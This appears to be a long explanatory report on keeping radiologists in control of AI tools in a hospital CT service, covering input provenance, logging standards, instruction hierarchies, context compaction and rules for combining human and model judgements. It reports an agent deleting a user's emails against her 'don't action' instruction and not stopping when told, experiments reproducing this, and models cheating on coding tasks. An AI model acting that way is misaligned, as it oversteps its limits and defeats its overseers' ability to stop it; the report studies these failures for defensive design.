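The software should take the source and identity of each input from the login through which it arrived, and ignore any claims about them in the text, since a message that begins "the radiologist confirms" may not come from a radiologist.

Labelling human input only works if people and machines have separate accounts. The tool's account should have no permission to create records labelled as human input. An AI agent that operates hospital software for a radiologist also needs its own account, because everything it enters through her login would be recorded under her name.

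Shared logins can cause the system to label one person's input as another's. If a senior radiologist's account stays logged in overnight, the system may give a junior doctor's comment the radiologist's authority level. Having each user tap a staff card is probably better than requiring a long password, which would slow an urgent override. The system should also prevent anyone from editing a label afterwards, and record any correction as a new entry.

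The hospital can demand stronger proof for inputs that remove a protection. An ordinary login is enough for an objection, because a false one wastes a few minutes of a radiologist's time. But cancelling the review of every scan from a new scanner could hide many missed bleeds, so the software could require a second person's login.

### What the draft logging standards ask for

Two draft standards cover the records that AI systems should keep. One is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging. It lists five possible parts of a log entry: a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person that generated the entry, a code for the type of event, the data themselves, and a severity rating. It includes a user override among its examples of events.

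The draft requires that logs let people trace the connections between events where this is feasible and necessary to manage risk. Technical documentation must specify any interaction with human controllers. The draft's three categories of events that trigger logging are normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support the AI Act and refers to the international standard. It requires AI systems to record events automatically throughout their life, so that suppliers can identify risks and deployers can monitor operation. If a possible harm is irreversible, suppliers must ensure that logs last until somebody can identify the harm and its cause. A clause on the people involved in reviewing results appears among the special rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so a hospital can't assume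 that it covers radiologists.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither standard was final on 5 June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 had just entered its enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment on a draft. Catalogue entries for the European versions list publication as expected in May and June 2027. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European bodies will skip the formal vote on accelerated AI standards if the enquiry is positive.

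The five parts listed in the international draft cover who, what and when. They don't include an authority level, a scope, an expiry time or whether a person had already seen the machine's output, so the hospital should ask for these fields in its contract. The hospital also needs more than a log of events, because the software has to check the label before it acts.

### How language models rank their inputs

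Suppose the CT service also uses a language model to draft reports and manage the reading queue. The model receives the hospital's rules, the radiologist's requests and old reports as one sequence of text. Special markers divide the sequence into messages and label each with a role. System messages contain the model provider's rules, developer messages contain the rules of the company that built the application, user messages contain the radiologist's requests, and tool messages contain results from other programs.

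An instruction hierarchy sets which message a model should follow when two conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Wallace and colleagues (2024), who ranked system messages first, then user messages, then tool messages. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user messages.

Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, also state the rule formally. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and work down from the highest role. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, then

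Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The model follows a lower instruction only if it is compatible with the higher ones. If the developer message forbids releasing a report with an open objection, the model can follow a radiologist's request to keep the report short, but it should refuse if she asks it to release the report before anyone has resolved the objection.

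Some companies publish their rankings. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, has five authority levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that GPT-5's system card also describes a chain of command, and that developers typically enforce such hierarchies through training.

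Training helps a model follow the higher-ranking message when two messages conflict. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks containing such conflicts, using simple programs to check whether it had followed the right message. Across 16 tests, the average share of conflicts it handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In one set of conflicts between developer and user messages, the share rose from 83% to 95%, but for conflicts between system and developer messages it stayed at 86%. OpenAI was testing its own small model. Many tests used deliberately difficult messages, so the failure rate in ordinary hospital work could be lower.

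A hospital has more ranks than these four roles can express, since the clinical lead, radiologists and emergency doctors would all send user messages. Zhang and colleagues therefore attach a number to each instruction and tell the model to follow the one with the lower number when two conflict. The surrounding software sets the numbers, so users can't raise their own priority. With k levels, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of levels that can conflict, or 10 for five levels and 66 for 12.

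With up to 12 levels, the leading models of early 2026 completed only about 40% of the tasks correctly. One mistake fails the whole task, so a model with an independent 86% chance of following each of six instructions would pass only about 40% of the time. More worryingly for a hospital, changing only the format of the rank labels lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should repeat its tests after changing either the model or the labels.

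### Separating instructions from data

Part of the difficulty is that language models convert every piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out that when trusted and untrusted text go through the same conversion, no tag remains to distinguish them. The model has to infer the difference from the markers and the surrounding words. This is the same problem as with the three scores in the database, except that the markers give the model some evidence.

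*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that whether a text is an instruction depends on context. For example, an old report might say "repeat the scan in six hours". That sentence is just information when a radiologist asks the model for a summary of the patient's history, but it is an instruction when she asks the model to carry out the report's recommendations.

To separate instructions from data, engineers can give them different embeddings, so that the same word enters the model in a different form depending on its source. The model still has to learn to treat the two differently. Engineers can also split the work between two models. One reads the old reports but can only fill in fixed fields, such as "previous bleed: yes or no". The other chooses actions and sees only those fields, so no sentence in an old report can reach it as an instruction. This separation is stricter,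 but it loses any detail that doesn't fit a field.

### Learned preferences and enforced rules

A model trained on an instruction hierarchy learns to favour higher-ranking instructions and usually follows them, but nobody can guarantee that it always will. Even if it failed only once in 1,000 actions, a service that took 2,000 actions a day would average two failures a day.

Ordinary code outside the model can enforce a rule instead. Before releasing a report on a scan, the program would carry out three steps:

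1. Look up every objection to that scan.
2. Select those that are still open and come from someone with a higher authority level than the tool.
3. If there are any, hold the report and notify the people who objected.

The language model can request the release any number of times, but only this program can carry it out. The rule works the same way every time and is easy to test.

However, code can only check what the record contains. It can't interpret "be careful with this one", and it will enforce a wrong label as strictly as a right one. Engineers may also leave a way for the model to release a report without passing the check. A language model handles vague requests and unforeseen situations better. The hospital should therefore use both, with code enforcing the few rules whose violation could seriously harm a patient.

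### How instructions disappear from a summary

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long task fills the window, many systems replace the earlier record with a summary (compaction). If the summary omits a human instruction, the model continues without it.

This reportedly happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest which emails to delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post on X, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent began deleting emails anyway. She wrote that the workflow had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. The agent did not stop when she messaged it to, so she had to run to the computer.

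Accounts differ on the damage. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. The explanation also relies on Yue's own account. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues have since reproduced the failure in an experiment, described in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026).

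They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, a similar inbox and a similar instruction. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted user message told it to continue but didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of these, the summary had omitted the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. Preserving the instruction's wording therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

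More capable models also lose instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested three models from early 2026 on long programming tasks with three rules, such as not using the internet. Even with an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule rarely returns. The average number of missing rules ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

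Salle and colleagues also examined 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that models keep the information needed to continue a task, and that prohibitions aren't needed for this. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

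Performance tests can easily miss the loss of rules during compaction. For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting more often made little difference to task scores, because the agent could reread its files. It couldn't recover the rules this way, because they existed only in the conversation. The study doesn't show that losing the rules caused the models to cheat, since the observed cheating began before the first summary.

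In the CT service, the clinical safety officer might write at 22:00: "Don't release 'clear' results from scanner 3 until a radiologist has read the scan." By 04:00, the language model's record of the night could read: "Scanner 3 is working again. Continue releasing the backlog." This summary would help the model finish its work, but it would no longer contain the safety officer's instruction.

### Storing standing instructions apart

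One partial solution is to keep the original request outside the summary. *RECAP* (2026) describes a system that does this and also keeps the most recent step. This system would preserve a rule that the hospital set at the start, but it would preserve the safety officer's later instruction only if the summary included it.

Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the software added to every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of instructions, while the summaries alone kept at most 12%. The model followed the instruction on 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%. Each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

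Even this system leaves the final choice to the model. The hospital needs to store the safety officer's instruction where no summary can alter it, and have ordinary code check it before each action. It could set five requirements:

1. Storage: the software keeps standing instructions in a register that the language model and the summarising program cannot change. A tester forces ten summaries in a row and checks that the register is the same afterwards.
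2. Check before acting: code outside the model looks up every current instruction that applies and blocks any action it forbids. A tester replaces the model with a script that attempts forbidden actions and checks that none succeeds.
3. Ending: an instruction stays in force until it expires or someone with enough authority cancels it. A tester tries to cancel one from the tool's account.
4. Failed check: if the register doesn't respond, "clear" results wait for a radiologist, while alerts about suspected bleeds still go out. A tester disconnects the register.
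5. Visibility: any overseer can see the current instructions, who gave them and when they expire. A tester asks the night radiologist which restrictions apply to scanner 3.

For the check to work, the software has to translate the safety officer's sentence into fields that record where the instruction applies (scanner 3), what it forbids (releasing unread "clear" results) and how long it lasts (until she cancels it). It should show her these fields and ask her to confirm them, because the translation will sometimes be wrong. If she writes something that code can't check, such as "take extra care with confused patients", the software should pass it to the language model and notify her that it can't enforce the instruction.

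## Combining human and machine judgements without averaging the human away

A provenance label lets the software identify an objection as the radiologist's. The combination rule then determines how the objection affects the result. The simplest rules, a mean and a majority vote, can each leave her with almost no influence.

### Means and majority votes

Suppose the hospital adds eight models to its CT tool, so that nine models now rate every scan. Each gives a score from 0 to 1 for "this scan is clear", and so does the radiologist. The software releases a "clear" result if the mean of the ten scores is above 0.5. On one scan, all nine models give 0.7. The radiologist sees a bleed and enters 0, the strongest objection the scale allows. The mean is

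(9 × 0.7 + 0) / 10 = 0.63,

so the "clear" result goes out. If she had entered 1, the mean would have been 0.73 and the result would have been the same. Her input isn't pivotal.

In an equal-weight mean of one person and n models, the person's weight is 1/(n + 1). With two models at 0.7, the radiologist's score of zero would have brought the mean down to 0.47 and stopped the result. With three models at 0.7, the mean is 0.53 and the result goes out. Adding the third model removes radiologists' power to stop a result, without anyone at the hospital having to decide that they should lose it.

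In practice, the hospital would need a much stricter threshold than 0.5, since a missed bleed does so much harm. If it required a mean above 0.998, a zero from the radiologist would always stop the result, because nine perfect scores and a zero average only 0.9. But a score of 0.97 from one model would also stop the result, even if the radiologist and the other eight models all gave a score of 1, so any input could block a result on its own, including the least reliable model.

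Voting has a similar problem. Suppose ten models and the radiologist each vote "clear" or "bleed", and six votes win. Each model votes "clear" 90% of the time, independently of the others. The radiologist's vote matters only if the models split five to five, which has a probability of

252 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0015,

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five models out of ten. She is therefore pivotal in about 0.15% of cases, or three of the day's 2,000 scans. These are unlikely to be the scans that need her most. When all ten models miss the same bleed, she loses the vote by ten to one. Real models don't fail independently, so the true figure will differ. Models that share some of their errors may split evenly more often than this, while models that always vote alike never split at all.

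### Ten models, little more than one opinion

A supporter of the mean could reply that ten models together know more than one radiologist, so she deserves only a small weight. That would be reasonable if the models made independent errors. Suppose instead that each model's error has the same variance σ² (the average squared size of the error) and that the errors of any two models have correlation r. The error of the mean of n models then has variance

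σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The mean of k independent models would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal shows how many independent models would carry the same evidence:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For ten models with r = 0.8, k is 10/8.2, or about 1.2.

Now add a radiologist whose errors also have variance σ² but are independent of the models' errors. If she has weight w and the models' mean has weight 1 − w, the combined error has variance

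w²σ² + (1 − w)²σ²/k.

This is smallest when w = (1 − w)/k, so her best weight is

w = 1 / (1 + k) = 1/2.2 ≈ 0.45.

The plain mean gives her a weight of 1/11, or 0.09, and its error variance is about 50% larger than that of the best mix. Adding more models hardly changes her best weight, which never falls below 0.44 because k approaches 1/r, here 1.25, as n grows. Forecasting researchers call this flaw in the plain mean the "shared-information problem". *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that when several forecasters have the same information, the mean overweights it.

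The figure of 0.45 depends on the assumptions. If the radiologist's errors are typically twice as large as a model's, their variance is four times as large and her best weight falls to 0.17, which is still almost double her weight in the plain mean. Independence matters even more. If her errors correlate with each model's at 0.8, as the models' errors do with one another, her best weight is exactly 1/11, the same as in the plain mean. A radiologist who sees the models' ratings before reading the scan may drift towards this level of correlation, in which case her rating adds little evidence.

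### How strongly models' errors correlate

The correlation of 0.8 is an illustration. Researchers have measured real correlations mostly among language models used as judges, which label or grade text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models together provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges.

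The nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may be a minority reading. But the models also shared errors on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

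Newer and more accurate models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company, so a hospital can't assume that buying from several suppliers gives it independent opinions.

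A panel can be useful even when its judges share errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations provided only about as much evidence as 2.6 independent ones would, but it still outperformed every single judge. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

The table applies the formulas above to these measurements. The best weight assumes that the person is as accurate as a typical model on the panel and makes independent errors.

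| Panel | Models | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent models | Best weight for the person | Weight in a plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

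None of these panels read CT scans, so the hospital would have to measure the correlation on its own cases, which takes many scans. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items, but those models were wrong about a third of the time. A tool that is wrong on 1% of scans would make only about two errors in 200, far too few to show how often another model makes the same errors.

### The broken-leg case

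Even with the best weight, the radiologist can't always stop a wrong result. With nine models and a correlation of 0.8, her best weight is again about 0.45. If all nine models give 0.7, her score of zero now lowers the combined score to 0.38 and stops the "clear" result. If they all give 0.95, the combined score is 0.52 and the "clear" result goes out, even if she knows the models are wrong.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described this situation in a 1954 book that compared experts' judgement with statistical formulas. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) retells his example. A statistical model predicts whether people will go to the cinema. However accurate it is on average, anyone who knows that a certain man has broken his leg can predict that he'll stay at home. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that he will go, and his friend, who has just driven him to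 hospital, gives 0%. Their mean is 45%, which is absurd. The friend knows a fact that makes the model's estimate irrelevant, so the software should treat the friend's input as a fact rather than average it with the estimate.

In the CT service, a radiologist may notice that the scan belongs to another patient. Even if ten models rated the images correctly, none of their ratings applies to the patient on the table. She needs a "wrong patient" button that withdraws every rating, because she can't express this error as a score on the "clear" scale. Other facts should go into the calculation as inputs. If the software didn't know that the patient takes blood thinners, it should add this to the record and recalculate the scan's priority.

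Sometimes a person has relevant information that the algorithm didn't use, but that information doesn't settle the prediction on its own. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking the person how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for that information, instead of asking for a separate forecast. In simplified mathematical models, the paper proves that this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. A likely reason is that a complete forecast also includes the person's errors about matters the algorithm already handles well.

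People may not make this distinction without help. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that they tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Someone who did this would underweight a fact like a broken leg and overweight an ordinary hunch.

Meehl himself favoured statistical methods over expert intuition. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which counts 136 studies and finds that no more than 5% favoured the expert's informal judgement. A review, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), concludes that his verdict has held up extremely well. The danger is therefore that reviewers treat too many cases as broken-leg exceptions. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, finds that human adjustments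 can improve computer forecasts by adding important information. They tend to do damage when they reflect optimism or office politics, or when they count information the forecast already includes. An emergency doctor who moves a patient up the queue because of blood thinners makes this last mistake if the software has already factored in the medication list.

The hospital can reduce the risk by accepting as facts only statements that somebody else can check. Staff can check "wrong patient" against the patient's wristband, but "this one worries me" is an opinion and belongs with the other judgements. The screen should also list the information the tool has used.

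Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, show how to find where experts can improve on an algorithm's predictions. They identify cases the algorithm cannot distinguish and use human judgement to tell them apart. The hospital could take scans the tool cannot tell apart and check whether the radiologists' independent findings still predict which patients had a bleed. If so, the radiologists are using something the tool lacks, and their judgement deserves more weight on scans of that kind.

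### What an objection can do

The engineers also need to know what kind of combination they are designing. Wilson, Natali and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, describe clinical systems along eight dimensions. Four concern the setting: how many people and algorithms take part, how much of the person's task the algorithm supports, how often they combine, and how easily each can get more information. The other four bear directly on the choice of rule:

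- Control relations: the person may control the decision, take part as the algorithm's peer, or simply receive the result.
- Informational overlap: a radiologist who sees only the image can read it differently from the tool, but she needs the patient's history to discover a broken leg.
- Input influence: if her actions change what the algorithm receives, its output is not an independent second opinion.
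- Output coverage: many systems send a signal only when they find something, and the software must never count their silence as a vote for "clear".

The table shows how six alternatives to the plain mean would handle the radiologist's objection in the earlier example, where nine models rated the scan at 0.7 and she rated it at 0.

| Rule | Effect of the objection |
|---|---|
| Evidence-based weights | The combined score falls to 0.38, so the "clear" result doesn't go out |
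| Veto | The "clear" result stops, and the scan waits for another decision |
| Strict priority | The report says "bleed" |
| Two-person confirmation | The "clear" result stops, because only one of two required people could still confirm it |
| Arbitration | A second radiologist decides |
| Separate channel for dissent | The "clear" result goes out with the objection attached, and a named person must answer it |

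Evidence-based weights make the best use of every input on average, provided the hospital has enough scans with known answers and independent judgements from everyone involved. But few hospitals could estimate a reliable weight for each radiologist, and the weights go out of date whenever a supplier updates a model. Weighting the models alone achieves little. In Kohli's tests, the established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use the right answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule. On eight new datasets, this method selected a plain majority every time.

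Weighting human judgement may also fail to provide the override that Article 14(4)(d) requires, because a radiologist with a weight of 0.45 can't reverse a result when the models are confident enough.

### When a veto reduces harm

A veto is a rule under which one objection blocks the outcome whatever the other inputs say. It protects patients from errors that all the models share, but it also blocks correct results. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer blocks, and f the share of right outputs that she blocks. If blocking a wrong output prevents harm H and blocking a right one causes harm C, a veto reduces expected harm when

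p × s × H > (1 − p) × f × C.

In the earlier example of flagged scans, the reviewers fix about 11 errors a day and wrongly overrule about 10 correct results. A veto therefore reduces harm if H is more than about 0.9 times C. "Clear" results easily meet this condition, because blocking a wrong one may save a life, while blocking a right one leads to a second reading.

The condition probably fails for "bleed" alerts. Blocking a false alarm saves the emergency team a few minutes, while blocking a true one could delay treatment until it is too late. The reviewer's accuracy is the same, but the values of H and C are swapped. The hospital should therefore let a radiologist hold back a "clear" result on her own, but require a further check before she silences an alert.

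The formula can also be used to identify a useless reviewer. If she blocks right and wrong outputs equally often, s equals f and the two cancel. Her veto then helps only if pH > (1 − p)C, and in that case the hospital would do better to release none of the tool's outputs.

Vetoes block more correct results when more people hold them. If five people can each veto a result, and each independently blocks 5% of correct ones, together they block 23% of correct results. A veto also leaves the case undecided, so a blocked scan needs a safe state, such as the front of the reading queue, until someone decides it.

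### Priority, confirmation and arbitration

Under strict priority, the radiologist's finding replaces the machine's. The rule is fast, easy to explain and leaves no doubt about who decided, but it also lets her mistakes through. If both kinds of error do equal harm, strict priority beats following the tool only if she is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. In the example above, she would be right in about 11 of 21 such cases, just over half.

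Two-person confirmation guards against one person's mistake. In the European Commission's current text of the AI Act, Article 14(5) requires it for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Deployers may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover the CT tool. It also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although these are among the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

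Most of the benefit of a second checker comes from the two people checking separately. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both confirm 5.5%, and if the second checker just copies the first, the figure stays at 10%. The hospital or police force pays for two people whether or not their errors are independent. It also loses correct identifications, because if each checker independently rejects 5% of true matches, the pair rejects almost 10%.

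This drawback is acceptable when doing nothing is fairly safe, as when a camera has matched a passer-by to a list of suspects, but requiring two signatures before treating a bleed would be dangerous.

Arbitration brings in another person only when the first two judgements differ. In double reading of mammograms, a third radiologist or a meeting typically settles any disagreement between the first two readers. A hospital can do the same with a radiologist and a tool. Suppose they judge 1,000 scans independently. The tool gets 10 wrong and the radiologist gets 30 wrong, including four scans that both get wrong. They therefore disagree on 32 scans, which a second radiologist can read in just over three hours. If she decides 90% of them correctly, about three errors remain among the disputed scans.

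The four shared errors also remain, because nobody disputed them. Arbitration therefore depends on the first two judgements being independent. If the radiologist sees the tool's rating first and adopts some of its errors, there are fewer disagreements, the service looks more efficient, and more bleeds go unnoticed. For the same reason, the arbitrator should read the scan before learning which finding came from the tool. Disputed cases also take longer, so the hospital must decide which finding applies in the meantime.

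A separate dissent channel lets people with no authority over the result object to it. For example, a technician may notice that scans from one machine look unusually grainy. She can't change a report, but she can attach an objection to it, and the clinical safety officer must answer her within a day. This takes little effort and may reveal a pattern that nobody sees in single cases. However, it doesn't help the current patient unless someone acts in time, so a hospital that gave its radiologists only this channel would have recreated the ceremonial logging set-up.

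### Evidence for and against combining people with machines

All of these rules depend on the person's judgement being worth including. The largest body of evidence suggests that leaving the task to either the person or the AI, whichever is better at it, often gives better results than combining them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI.

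That review mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using 420 papers that were almost all different from those in the earlier one. They found the same pattern. Human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), compared with 0.23 in the 2024 review.

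The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied enormously between experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two reviews with hardly any studies in common found effects in the same direction, and a hospital should take the result seriously. If its tool is clearly better than its radiologists at some task, letting the radiologists make the final decision on every scan will probably lower average accuracy.

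It is less clear how far this counts against the rules above. According to the 2024 review, research has concentrated on systems that offer people a suggestion, sometimes with a confidence level or an explanation. People using these systems see the machine's answer before they decide, and combine it with their own judgement in their heads. Software that collects independent judgements and combines them by a tested rule works differently. In the 2026 review, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers stress that this analysis was exploratory.

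In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled independent diagnoses of 2,133 written cases from physicians and five language models. The physicians contributed 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses through an online platform, and the models produced lists for the same cases. The software gave each diagnosis a score of 1/r, where r is its place on a list, multiplied the score by a weight for whoever wrote the list, and added up the results across lists. It learned the weights from a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

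Suppose a model with weight 0.5 ranks meningitis first and migraine second, while a physician with weight 0.4 lists only migraine. Meningitis scores 0.5, and migraine scores 0.25 from the model plus 0.4 from the physician, or 0.65, so migraine comes first. The physician changes the result despite her smaller weight because the model also ranked her diagnosis second.

One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of error. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it in 30% to 38% of cases. When both were wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer, so right answers received points from several lists more often than wrong ones did.

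When there are only two options, wrong answers can't differ from each other. If the radiologist and the tool are both wrong about whether a patient is bleeding, they give the same answer. The CT service should therefore expect a smaller benefit from pooling than this study found. The study's cases were also written descriptions without images, chosen partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what pooling would achieve in clinics. The language models are now several generations old, and physicians might add less to a stronger model.

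Pooling also hasn't been tested much in real clinics. Wilson and colleagues examined 70 studies of realistic clinical use. A person controlled the algorithm's output in 49 of them, and none had a person and an algorithm taking part as peers. The search wasn't systematic, so it may have missed relevant studies.

### A rule for the CT service

The evidence doesn't favour one rule for every decision. The CT service could apply several, in this order:

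1. Facts: if a radiologist records that a scan belongs to another patient or is incomplete, the software withdraws every rating of that scan.
2. A bleed that the tool missed: the radiologist's finding replaces the "clear" rating immediately. A second radiologist reads the scan later, since an error here is less dangerous.
3. An alert that the radiologist rejects: her finding goes into the report immediately, but the emergency team also sees that the tool disagrees. A second radiologist reads the scan within 15 minutes, and the team keeps the patient ready for treatment until then.
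4. Everything else: weighted scores decide only the order in which people read the remaining scans.

The radiologist can still override any rating without asking permission. The second reading checks her decision afterwards, and it comes sooner where a mistake would do more harm. The 15 minutes are an assumption, and the hospital would have to set its own figure based on its treatment times and staffing. It should also count how often radiologists' inputs are pivotal once the service is running.

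### 500 corrections among a million labels

Radiologists' objections can also improve the tool's next version, but retraining can dilute them as much as averaging does. Suppose engineers train the new version on a million scans. The old version labelled 999,500 of them, and radiologists corrected the labels on the other 500. A model that learned every machine label and ignored every correction would still get an excellent overall score, matching 99.95% of the labels.

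The mix of labels among similar scans matters as well as the overall share. Suppose all 500 corrections concern thin bleeds under the skull, and the data contain another 2,000 such bleeds that the old version wrongly labelled "clear". Then 80% of the labels for these scans train the model to repeat the mistake. Without the contradictory labels, 500 corrections might be enough. The engineers should therefore search for scans similar to the corrected ones and have radiologists relabel them where possible.

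They can also give corrections more weight. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, and engineers can count each correction as if it appeared λ times. The corrections' share of the total is then

500λ / (999,500 + 500λ).

A weight of about 222 raises the corrections' share to 10%. Among the thin bleeds, a weight of four is enough to balance the 2,000 wrong labels, and a weight of 36 gives the corrections a 90% share.

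If 25 of the 500 corrections are wrong, a weight of 222 makes them count as 5,550 wrong labels. With a weight that large, the model may also memorise the corrected scans instead of learning what thin bleeds look like. Because these corrections all change "clear" to "bleed", heavy weighting makes bleeds seem more common than they are, which can raise the tool's probabilities for every patient. Even with heavy weighting, the new version may still get corrected scans wrong.

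Keeping some corrections as tests provides that check. The engineers leave these corrections out of training, and the hospital rejects any new version that fails too many of them, however high its average on the other scans. But the model learns nothing from corrections used only as tests. The hospital could use 250 corrections for training, with a moderate weight, and keep 250 as tests, making sure that no patient's scans appear in both groups.

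The old version of the model got every scan in these tests wrong, so almost any change will look like an improvement. The hospital should add scans that the old version got right, to check whether the new version gets any of them wrong. If engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes, the tests gradually become training data, so radiologists should add new cases with each release. Some scans are ambiguous and some corrections are mistakes, so a second radiologist should confirm each correction before the hospital uses it to reject a new version.

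## Making an override or a stop take effect

Even if the combination rule gives a radiologist's objection priority over the tool, the objection protects the patient only if it takes effect before the harm occurs and stays in force.

### The time budget

An overseer can prevent harm only if

t_alert + t_notice + t_decide + t_act + t_stop < t_harm.

Timing starts when the machine goes wrong. The terms on the left are the time the system takes to raise an alert, the time the person takes to notice it, decide and act, and the time the machine takes to stop. The term on the right is the time until harm occurs.

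Suppose the language model that manages the CT service's queue starts to release "clear" results that no radiologist has read. After 10 seconds, the first result reaches an emergency doctor's phone and nobody can recall it. The software takes 1 second to raise an alert. The radiologist needs 3 seconds to notice it, 5 to decide and 1 to press "stop", and the release program needs 2 more to halt:

1 + 3 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 12 seconds.

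The stop comes two seconds too late. The hospital has four remedies:

- Earlier warning: the model must announce each release 5 seconds before it begins, which gives the radiologist 15 seconds instead of 10.
- Automatic hold: the alert itself halts the release program, and nothing goes out until she approves it. The hold takes effect after 3 seconds, however long she needs.
- Slower action: every "clear" result waits 30 seconds in an outbox.
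- Not counting the person as a safeguard: if none of these is possible, the hospital must show that the system is safe enough without her, or restrict what it may do.

The time budget should be based on slow responses rather than average ones. If the total time is normally distributed with a mean of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the radiologist will still miss a 10-second limit about 16% of the time.

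### Tempe: the driver as the last barrier

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

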